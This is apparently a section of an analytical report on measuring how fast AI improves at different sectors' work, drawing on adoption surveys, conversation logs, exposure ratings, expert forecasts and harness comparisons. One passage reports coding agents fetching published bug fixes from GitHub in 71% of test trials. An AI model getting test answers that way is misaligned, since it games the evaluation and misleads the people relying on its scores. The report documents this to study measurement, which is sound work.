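The new series is still too short and noisy to show how fast adoption is changing in each sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives AI use rates for early May 2026 of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail, and finds no significant change in information or finance since December. But the rate in finance was about 30% in December, so it rose by about 4 points in five months, the same pace as in the year before. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research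 organisation, puts the standard error of the sector estimates at 1 to 3 points. With a standard error of 2 points on each estimate, the true change in finance could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9, so the survey can't be used to determine whether adoption there has stalled.

Estimates for smaller groups are even noisier. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* reports a drop of 17.5 points in New Mexico and a rise of 14.9 in Tampa. It is unlikely that so many firms in New Mexico stopped using AI.

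Surveys of workers can rank industries in a different order. Using the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, Allen finds that use at work grew fastest in manufacturing in the year to November 2025. It rose by 58% there and by around 30% in finance. Both industries gained roughly 14.5 percentage points, but manufacturing grew faster in relative terms because it started from 25% and finance from about 48%. The gains in log-odds were also close, at 0.67 in manufacturing and 0.59 in finance.

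Percentage growth can be especially misleading where hardly any firms used AI at the start. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, finance had the highest growth of any Australian industry, with adoption rising 24-fold from 1% in 2021–22 to 24%. That was still well below the 38% in information and media.

Canada offers a comparison over a full year. Statistics Canada reports these shares of businesses using AI to produce goods or deliver services:

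| Industry | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 31.7% | 40.4% | 0.38 |
| Information and culture | 35.6% | 42.3% | 0.28 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 30.6% | 32.4% | 0.08 |

Adoption rose more than four times as fast in finance as in professional services, which include many software developers, but on benchmarks AI improved much faster at software than at finance. One reason for the mismatch may be that "AI" in these surveys includes older kinds of machine learning, such as the data analysis that banks have done for years, while the benchmarks test language models.

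### What counts as an adopter

The American headline figures count each firm once, whether it has three employees or 30,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that 18% of firms use AI, but that these firms employ 32% of workers. Their data come from about 117,000 businesses, around 10% of those the Census Bureau contacted. Weighting by employment can even reverse a trend. In late 2025, when the share of firms using AI had just climbed to 10%, Mint reported that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses.

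A yes-or-no question also misses most of what happens after a firm adopts AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. A bank that goes from one pilot project to using AI in every department would answer yes both times. In industries where most large firms have already said yes, measured adoption may slow just as use within firms grows rapidly.

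Firms' expectations offer a partial check on these trends. Goldschlag found that in November 2025 manufacturers expected AI adoption to rise by 5 to 6 points in six months, and financial firms by about 3. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that such forecasts come within 2 points of the outcome on average, but that accuracy varies greatly between industries. The two forecasts differ by only 2 to 3 points, so an error of 2 points could account for most of the gap.

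### Conversation logs

AI companies can see which tasks people use their models for. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks. The most common were mostly related to coding, and the top ten accounted for 24% of conversations. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

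These reports measure each task's share of conversations, and shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose 40 of every 100 conversations are about coding and 10 are about teaching. If half of the coding conversations move to a separate product outside the count, 80 conversations remain and teaching's share rises from 10% to 12.5%. Teachers appear to use AI a quarter more, although their use has not changed. To measure growth in an occupation's use of AI, researchers would need the number of conversations per worker.

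The reports are also hard to compare because the method changes. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled data at a higher rate, introduced a new way of labelling what each conversation produced, and gave separate results for chat, its Cowork product and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

One company's logs also leave out everyone who uses only a rival's model or doesn't use AI. The business data cover only Anthropic's own API, so they miss companies that reach Claude through another firm's cloud service. Anthropic publishes figures only for tasks with enough conversations or accounts, which in January 2026 meant 17.2% of O\*NET tasks. The United States accounts for 21.6% of global Claude use, and Anthropic found that US states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more. beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, which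 reposts the company's text, reports far more conversations about computer-related tasks than the number of such workers would predict.

Competition between developers can therefore look like a change in how much a whole occupation uses AI. If Claude becomes better than its rivals at coding, programmers may switch to it, and the amount of coding in Anthropic's logs will rise even if programmers use AI no more than before. Logs from several companies would help researchers distinguish switching between products from growth in use. In the Bing Copilot data that Tomlinson and Jaffe studied, gathering information and writing were more prominent than coding, so which occupations seem to use AI most depends partly on whose logs a researcher reads.

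### How closely use follows capability

Use follows capability to some extent. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) had a language model rate whether a leading AI model with typical tools could perform each of the 19,265 O\*NET tasks to a professional standard. He averaged the ratings for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight, and compared the averages with a measure of observed use from the Anthropic Economic Index. The correlation was 0.60 across all the occupations he could match and 0.48 among "cognitive" ones, such as management, law, computing and office support. Differences in rated capability therefore account for 36% of the variation in use across all matched occupations (0.60²) and 23% among the cognitive ones.

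The lower figure doesn't mean that capability matters less in white-collar work. Occupations in that group resemble each other more, and a narrower range weakens any correlation. The standard deviation of the capability ratings is 0.19 across all occupations and 0.14 among the cognitive ones, a ratio u of 0.74. If the relationship and the scatter around it were the same in both groups, the expected correlation would be

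0.60 × u / √(1 − 0.60² + 0.60² × u²) ≈ 0.48

which is exactly what Gan found.

Much of the remaining variation could come from the obstacles listed earlier, since the ratings ignore whether using AI for a task is lawful or economical. Some must also come from errors in the ratings and from the bias of Claude's users towards programming. The correlation compares levels of ability and use, with ratings based on 2026 models and conversations starting in December 2024, so it can't show whether use grows fastest in the occupations where AI improves fastest. To test that, researchers would need to rate the same tasks for models from several years and correlate the changes in ratings with the changes in use.

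Wan and colleagues also found a large gap between estimated exposure and Claude use at the level of tasks, and exposure was higher than use in every major occupation group. They identified 7,159 tasks on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, and 79.4% of these had little or no Claude use. The other 20.6% had more. If the team rated nearly all O\*NET tasks, the equivalent share for tasks with smaller savings is about 5%, so Claude use was about four times as likely on tasks with the larger savings.

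The threshold for counting a task as used makes the gap look wider than it is. A task counts only if it makes up at least 0.0025% of work conversations, or one in 40,000. Programmers' tasks easily reach that share, but a task in an occupation with a few thousand members might not, even if all of them used Claude for it.

### From more code to more products

Output is a stricter test than use, because people can use AI a lot and produce little more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

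The two figures are compatible if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Let q be the share of that work that was coding before AI, and s how many times faster coding has become. The time per release falls to

(1 − q) + q / s

of its old value. A 180% increase in activity makes s equal to 2.8, and releases rise by 30% if q is about 36%. In that case even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because planning, testing and review would take as long as before. This is a rough calculation, since 180% is the highest estimate and more activity is not the same as faster work. Programmers may also produce more code for each release, or throw more of it away.

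The same limit applies to the physicians in Lynch's report who spent up to 83% less time writing notes. If notes used to take a fifth of their day, this frees about a sixth of the day, enough to see at most 20% more patients. An AI system could become much better at writing notes while the hospital's output barely increased.

Effects on whole industries are harder to detect. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69% of firms use AI but report little effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. According to TechInformed, the Atlanta Fed did find productivity gains, which vary by sector and should strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2019 with later data on their industries' output and productivity. They found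 some links, notably with more intensive use of research and development, but often no clear connection.

Small effects are easy to miss in industry productivity data. If a fifth of an industry's equally sized firms use AI and become 3% more productive, the industry as a whole gains 0.6%, which ordinary yearly changes could hide. Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't improving at an industry's work.

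### Reliability in real workplaces

Deployment data can still reveal problems that tests miss. At work, someone has to find the right documents, get permission to use them, check the answer and enter it into the firm's systems. Problems at any of these steps can lead staff to abandon a model that does well on tests. Real use also produces situations that test designers didn't foresee, like the freeway construction zone that several Waymo cars drove into.

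A firm can measure AI's reliability by recording how often employees correct or discard its answers, and how long this takes. These records reflect the firm's own mix of easy and hard cases, which no general benchmark can reproduce. They also depend on how skilled the employees are at using AI. The Decoder reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. This may be partly because people who get poor results are more likely to give up, but some users have probably learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them. A firm's success rate could therefore rise even if the model stayed the same. To measure improvement in the model alone, the firm would have to test old and new versions at the same time, on the same kinds of task and with equally experienced staff.

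## Expert ratings and forecasts by occupation

Researchers can ask for judgements about any occupation, including those where no one has tried AI or built a benchmark. In some studies, raters judge what AI can do now, and in others, experts forecast when AI will be able to do a given job. Ratings show how fast AI is improving only if someone repeats them with the same method for a later date, which most exposure studies have not done.

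### Linking AI applications to human abilities

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) describes an index that links AI applications to human abilities, and those abilities to occupations. It covers ten applications, such as image recognition, translation, language modelling and abstract strategy games. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, tracked progress in each. Online workers then judged how closely each application relates to each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness.

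In the 2021 version of the index, as *Follow the money* (2024) explains, an ability's exposure is the sum of these judgements:

exposure of an ability = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀

Each r measures how closely the ability is related to one application. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is to the job and how much of it the job requires.

The 2018 version also accounted for how much each application had progressed in the Foundation's records. The 2021 sum gives all ten applications equal weight, which can change the result a lot. The next table uses invented relatedness scores and the assumption that language modelling has progressed three times as fast as image recognition.

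| Ability | Related to image recognition | Related to language modelling | Exposure, equal weights | Exposure, weighted by progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near vision | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Written comprehension | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The two abilities look equally exposed with equal weights, but weighting by progress makes written comprehension twice as exposed, because AI has improved faster at what that ability depends on. The 2018 method could therefore produce a rough rate for each occupation, but only from its mix of abilities. A radiographer and a jeweller would get the same rate of progress for near vision, even if AI had improved only at reading scans.

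The 2021 index has no time dimension, so it can't show how fast AI is improving. It also gives recognising musical instruments as much weight as language modelling. For their 2023 paper, Felten and his colleagues recalculated the scores for language modelling alone, and legal services ranked among the most exposed industries.

The online workers' judgements are another weakness. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that they reflect general perceptions, which may oversimplify what a job requires.

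### Rating tasks one at a time

Eloundou and colleagues (2024) skipped abilities and had raters judge O\*NET tasks directly. A task counts as exposed if access to AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which builds on their method, each task falls into one of four classes:

- E0: no meaningful exposure
- E1: exposed to a general-purpose AI system as it stands
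- E2: exposed once someone adds software or connects the AI to a firm's systems
- E3: exposed if the AI can also interpret images

To get a single score for an occupation, researchers must decide how much E2 and E3 tasks count compared with E1 tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* calls this weight δ and notes that it isn't an empirical quantity. Suppose that 20% of an occupation's work is E1 and 40% is E3. Its exposure is 20% if δ is 0, 40% if δ is 0.5 and 60% if δ is 1.

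The weight δ also affects the measured rate of improvement. If general-purpose models learn to interpret images, all the E3 tasks become E1 and the occupation's exposure is 60% regardless of δ. Exposure therefore rises by 40 percentage points if δ was 0, by 20 points if it was 0.5, and not at all if it was 1.

The 50% threshold also obscures some progress. If the time AI saves on a task rises from 10% to 45%, the task still counts as unexposed, but a rise from 45% to 55% makes it count in full.

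Eloundou and colleagues' ratings describe AI at one point in time. *Who Counts as Exposed?* offers an index that researchers can re-estimate, because each rating uses retrieved evidence about what AI can currently do. Repeating the ratings would give a rate of change, provided the rater and its standards stayed the same. If a newer language model did the second rating, part of the measured change might come from the switch in raters.

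### The OECD's levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI against nine human abilities in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. Three concern the physical world (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence), and the other six include language, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. Each ability has a five-level scale, where level 5 means AI can match every aspect of the human ability. The report places current systems between levels 2 and 3.

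The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that experts rate AI at the highest level at which its performance is robust and reliable. They use test results where tests exist and their own judgement elsewhere. They have decades of benchmarks for language and vision, but no formal assessments of social interaction or creativity.

These ratings date from November 2024. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's website about AI policy, said that they needed updating and that new ones would follow in early 2026. Comparing the two sets would give a rough rate of improvement, but only in whole levels. AI could improve at an ability for years without reaching the next level, then reach it through a small further gain. The step from level 2 to level 3 in vision may also differ in size from the same step in social interaction, so the scales can't show which is improving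 faster.

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with the requirements of about 900 occupations. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) gives the average gap between the two for several groups.

| Occupation group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
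| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Law is therefore among the groups furthest from AI's abilities, although the language-modelling index ranks legal services among the most exposed industries. Both results can be right, because much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing, which the language-modelling index picks up, but the job also demands a high level of judgement and social understanding, which widens the OECD's gap between the job's demands and AI's abilities.

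### Four stages of AI

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rated the same tasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. This measures how much each occupation's exposure to AI changed between stages, as well as its level at each stage.

One language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated each one's share of the task's time. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at every stage. They estimated how much of its time AI could save (A), whether AI could complete it alone to a professional standard (B), and whether a person would keep an advantage at it (C). B and C are yes-or-no ratings, which become percentages when averaged over the task's time. The exposure score is

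E = [ A + B + (100 − C) ] / 3

The paper gives the Anthropic model's ratings for preparing a tax return, which has six subtasks.

| Stage | Time saved (A) | AI completes alone (B) | Human advantage (C) | Exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | 21.1 | 0 | 80 | 13.7 |
| Chatbots | 37.8 | 0 | 80 | 19.2 |
| Reasoning models | 48.1 | 0 | 20 | 42.7 |
| Agents | 55.1 | 80 | 20 | 71.7 |

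The time saved rises by only 7 points between reasoning models and agents, but exposure rises by 29. Nearly all of the rise in exposure comes from four subtasks that the rater judged agents could complete alone, whereas reasoning models could complete none. Yes-or-no ratings can turn a gradual improvement into a jump, much as Eloundou and colleagues' 50% threshold does.

Mean rated exposure across all occupations rises from about 12 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The rise is very uneven, and the standard deviation between occupations grows from 7 to 17 points. Computer programmers have the largest rise, 64.7 points, and a group of food-service workers that includes dining-room attendants has the smallest, 8.6 points.

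As with benchmark scores, whether the spread between occupations is growing depends on the scale. It grew from 7 to 17 in absolute terms but shrank relative to the mean, from 58% (7/12) to 38% (17/45).

Mean exposure rose by 9 points from chatbots to reasoning models and by another 9 from reasoning models to agents. The speed of this rise depends on which date is used for each stage. Dominski and colleagues give each stage a release date and a later date when people began to use it widely at work.

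| Step | Points a year, by release date | Points a year, by date of wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots to reasoning models | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning models to agents | 13.5 | 9.0 |

The rate of progress almost tripled based on one set of dates but less than doubled based on the other. The first stage has no comparable date, so the 15-point rise that came with chatbots can't be converted to a rate.

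The ratings for some occupations also conflict with the benchmarks. Exposure rose by 11.4 points for programmers and 19.1 for miscellaneous office support workers from reasoning models to agents, yet scores on Terminal-Bench's developer tasks rose unusually fast over roughly this period. Programmers' exposure had less room to rise because it had already risen by 53.3 points before agents. Once a rater decides that AI can complete a subtask alone, the rating can't rise further, even if the quality of the AI's work improves.

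### What the instructions decide in advance

The study's prompts did not allow scores to fall from one stage to the next, and the researchers corrected any that did, so no occupation could show AI getting worse. That is reasonable for AI as a whole, but it means random errors can only show up as no change or as progress.

The prompt for B also has the models assume that AI can't complete physical subtasks at any current stage. Physical work takes up about a quarter of all task time. The assumption guaranteed small rises for roofers and dishwashers, and it accounts for part of the gap between them and programmers. The ratings therefore aren't evidence that AI improves more slowly at physical work.

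This may also explain a conflict with the OECD's index, in which food preparation is closer to AI's abilities than sales or law. Kitchen work demands little writing or abstract reasoning, so AI meets most of its requirements and the overall gap between AI's abilities and the job's demands is small. But if AI can't handle the plates, it can do hardly any of the work, so a rating of the tasks themselves is low.

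Law and licensing also affect the scores. The prompts count a legal requirement for a human as a human advantage, and the versions of A and B that the paper uses take into account cost, regulation and firms' readiness. If only a licensed person may complete a subtask, B is 0 and C is 100, so the subtask's exposure can't exceed 33 even if AI reduces the person's time to almost nothing. If AI improved equally fast at medical and marketing work, the measured rise would therefore still be smaller in medicine.

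Dominski and colleagues also calculated scores with A and B rated on capability alone. The average task's score then rises by 39.3 points over the four stages instead of 32.5. Tasks rank in a similar order by score increase in both versions (correlation 0.93). C is the same in both, so the capability version still includes legal barriers.

### Why agreement between raters is not accuracy

The three models' ratings agree closely, with pairwise correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 for tasks and above 0.9 for occupations, but all three models could be making the same mistakes.

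Suppose that each rating is the sum of three independent parts:

rating = truth + shared error + the rater's own error

Two raters' scores have the first two parts in common, so the correlation between them is

(variance of truth + variance of shared error) / total variance

If truth accounts for 90% of the variance in ratings and there is no shared error, the correlation between raters is 0.9, and each rater's correlation with the truth is √0.9, or about 0.95. If truth accounts for 50% and shared error for 40%, the correlation between raters is still 0.9, but each rater's correlation with the truth is only √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging three raters raises this only to 0.73, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

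The three models are likely to share errors because they worked from the same prompts, the same subtasks (which one of the models had written) and the same descriptions of the four stages. Developers also train their models on much of the same text, which may include earlier exposure studies.

The models' ratings agree less on the quantities that matter for measuring speed. For the rise in a task's score over the four stages, each model's average rank correlation with the other two is between 0.76 and 0.80. OpenAI's model gave the highest scores of the three for the earliest stage and the lowest for agents, and Anthropic's did the reverse. Their scores therefore largely match on which tasks are most exposed but differ on how much AI has improved.

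Levels depend even more on the rater. A fourth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave tasks an average rating of 27.3 at the agent stage, compared with 47.1 from Anthropic's model. If a researcher had used DeepSeek's model one year and Anthropic's the next, exposure would have appeared to rise by about 20 points even if AI had not changed.

The rise in an occupation's score correlates at 0.71 with the share of its workers who say they use generative AI, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which come from a single point in time, correlate with use about as strongly, at 0.73, and the two measures correlate at 0.90. The rise may mostly reflect how much of an occupation's work suits language models, which ratings from a single point in time can also show. Use is also a poor test of the ratings' accuracy, since it depends on cost and company policy too.

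A better test would compare the ratings with results on actual work. A researcher could take tasks that the models rate as ones agents can complete alone, have agents do them, and ask people in the occupation to grade the results, as Mertens and colleagues did with written answers. Repeating this with models from each stage would show whether the measured rises are real.

### Forecast dates

Forecasts give a date instead of a rating. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions have stayed nearly identical, which makes the surveys easier to compare than most exposure ratings.

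Grace and colleagues published the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). These were the median dates by which researchers expected AI to outperform people:

| Task or occupation | Median date in the 2016 survey |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
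| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model without help, and create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician.

The surveys also include two broader questions about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation will be fully automatable.

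| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the newest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, but in the newest survey it is 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why, and suggest that the wording and definitions may be part of the reason. The gap between the answers to the two questions is far larger than the 17 years by which the date for every task moved between the 2022 and 2024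 surveys.

An effect this large can distort comparisons between forecasts for different fields. If one question is about "reading X-rays" and another about "being an accountant", the second may get a later date just because it names an occupation. A fair comparison would use questions about a single task in both fields or a whole occupation in both.

The newest survey went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those researchers. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were almost two years old when they were published, so they predate most AI agents.

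The date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task has moved earlier in each new survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. If forecasters had fully used what they knew, new information should have led them to move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, and the respondents changed between surveys, but the pattern suggests that researchers have tended to underestimate progress in general.

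### Where the forecasts went wrong

The clearest underestimate is in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes forecasts from a regular panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and the panel gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

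The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had by then fixed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and those errors may have lowered earlier scores. Still, AI solved nearly all the hardest problems more than three years before the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance of reaching 75% on easier ones.

Driving, by contrast, may take AI longer to master than forecast. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would be able to write school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write good school essays by 2023, three years early. The truck-driving forecast could still prove right, but Waymo had to stop its driverless freeway rides in November 2026, so AI can no longer master truck driving early and looks likely to do so late. The gap between the two tasks, which the researchers expected to be about a year, is already at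 least three years.

This fits METR's finding that AI improved much faster at mathematics than at driving, but three cases are too few to rank fields by how well experts predict them. Success is also harder to define in truck driving than on a mathematics test. An AI system may drive well on one route in good weather but be unable to replace a driver who also secures loads and deals with breakdowns.

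Short-term forecasts by people who follow AI closely have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its respondents' median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. They expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030, twelve years before the AI Impacts date for every task. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been unusually well informed or optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection among the known biases of expert surveys.

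Forecasts about jobs can be wrong even when forecasts about AI's abilities are right. An economist cited by InvestmentNews observed that diagnostic imaging centres, which many people expected to cut staff, were hiring in spring 2026 because cheaper scans had increased demand. Rising employment there isn't evidence that AI has been slow to improve at reading scans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, settling this will take more extensive tests in areas such as legal and scientific reasoning. A forecast for law therefore depends on how general the forecaster thinks AI's reasoning is, as well as on what they know about law.

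### Nursing, management and knowledge of one's own field

Expert judgement is most useful where no benchmark exists. Nobody can easily score a manager's handling of a dispute or a nurse's decision to call a doctor, but people who do this work can say which parts of it AI could handle. They can also point out parts that a test designer would overlook, such as noticing that a patient who says she is fine has stopped eating.

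Ratings by language models add less here than their full coverage suggests. Dominski and colleagues' prompt on human advantage gives examples of work that people do better than AI, including an experienced nurse reading a patient's distress signals and a manager leading a team through a difficult transition. For these two occupations, the models' ratings therefore partly reflect the researchers' own examples.

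Human raters have a different problem, since few of them know both the work and the technology. AI researchers may expect progress in nursing too soon because they picture the job as a short list of routine tasks, while nurses may judge AI by a free chatbot they tried a year ago. People may also see the difficulties in their own job more clearly than those in other jobs. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected machines to take over AI research later than surgery. They may have been right, but surgeons might well have predicted the opposite order.

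A constant bias in the ratings would have little effect on the measured rate of improvement, as with errors in human task times. The rate would be wrong if the bias changed, for example because nurses got used to AI and expected more of it, or began to worry about their jobs. Researchers could check for this by mixing some of the previous year's AI answers, unlabelled, into each new round. If the old answers got lower ratings than before, the raters would have become stricter, and researchers could correct for the change.

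A survey could test whether knowledge of one's own field affects forecasts by asking both nurses and AI researchers when AI will be able to do a set of nursing tasks and a set of AI research tasks. The OECD has planned a monthly expert panel to judge AI abilities that public benchmarks don't cover, and new tests for some of those abilities from 2027. Researchers could then compare the panel's judgements with test results for the same abilities.

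## Crediting a gain to a cause or a sector

Measuring how fast AI improves at a sector's work doesn't show why it improves. If a law firm finds that this year's model makes far fewer mistakes than last year's, the cause could be a better model, better software around it or an easier test. It may also be unclear which sector to credit, because the same general model serves lawyers, programmers and nurses. An improvement in law may come from training that the developer paid for to attract programmers.

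### Why a score can rise

A higher score can have at least six causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| A better general model | Test old and new models in many unrelated fields and see whether all the scores rise |
| Training aimed at the field | Compare two versions of one model, with and without that training |
| A better harness | Run the same model in the old harness and the new one |
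| More computing per answer | Give the old and new models the same budget |
| Leaked test items | Add newly written tasks that no model could have seen |
| A changed grader | Have the new grader mark the old answers again |

Anyone with access to both models can do most of these checks. Usually only the developer can check the effect of training aimed at the field, because that requires a version of the model made without that training.

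More computing power helps most where answers are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of a set of programming problems. If it makes eight independent attempts at each and runs tests to find a correct answer, it solves about 94% of them (1 − 0.7⁸). A lawyer's letter has no such test, so eight drafts help only if someone can tell which is best.

The effect of training can be hard to separate from that of computing. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied open models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and a reward strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. On AIME problems, the smaller trained model did better than the original with few attempts per problem, but the original caught up when both had 64. Much of the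 gain from training there was therefore a better chance of finding the answer early. The larger trained model kept its lead over its original however many attempts they had. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper, reports that several celebrated gains in reasoning shrink when models have equal budgets.

Answers can leak during a test as well as in training. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave coding agents real software bugs to fix. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. Such leaks probably inflate scores more in software, where many fixes are public, than in fields whose documents are confidential.

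Testing on new tasks can show how much of a gain comes from leaks of the old ones. If the score rises by 20 points on the old tasks but only 12 on new ones of equal difficulty, leaks may explain the other 8 points. To check that the two sets are equally difficult, evaluators can test a model trained before either existed, which should score about the same on both.

### Grace's study of six domains

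Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, asked how much of the progress in computing came from better algorithms and how much from faster hardware. Her domains were Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Where possible, she estimated the algorithms' contribution by subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from the total improvement.

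| Field | Improvement | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year over four decades | About half, with very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three decades | Around half |
| Physics simulation | Varied between simulations | Roughly half |
| Factoring | About 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Unclear |

Overall, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If the two gains can simply be added together, algorithms account for a third to a half of the total. But simple addition may be wrong, because some algorithms are worth using only on a fast computer. Subtracting hardware's contribution then credits the algorithm with the entire gain from combining the two.

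Grace also found that the choice of problems affected the measured rate. In satisfiability competitions, programs improved by 5% to 15% a year, but surveys of problems picked afterwards showed much faster progress. She therefore recommended relying on assessments planned before the results were known. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) later covered a much wider range of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

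Her results cover progress up to 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning has since sped up. The method is still useful, but a modern study has to separate more than two causes.

### Keeping the model fixed and changing the harness

Liu and Han applied the same idea to coding agents. They ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They also reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by chance.

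No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running the test again. On a larger set, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 percentage points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the weakest model passed about 23% of the hardest tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 81%.

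Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit a length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. These exceptions can distort the measured rate of improvement, as the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and its predecessor show.

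| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tasks passed of 45 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tasks passed of 45 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −3 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +18 |

The newer model scores much higher, slightly higher or slightly lower than the older one, depending on the harness. These scores are averages of one or two runs on only 45 tasks, so the small differences are indistinguishable from chance, and chance may explain part of the large one.

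Other comparisons have found larger effects. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some of the largest published gaps may come from faulty connections between the harness and the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which the updates brought no significant gain when the model stayed the same. Updates to a good harness may therefore explain little of the recent progress in coding, even if replacing a poor one helps a lot.

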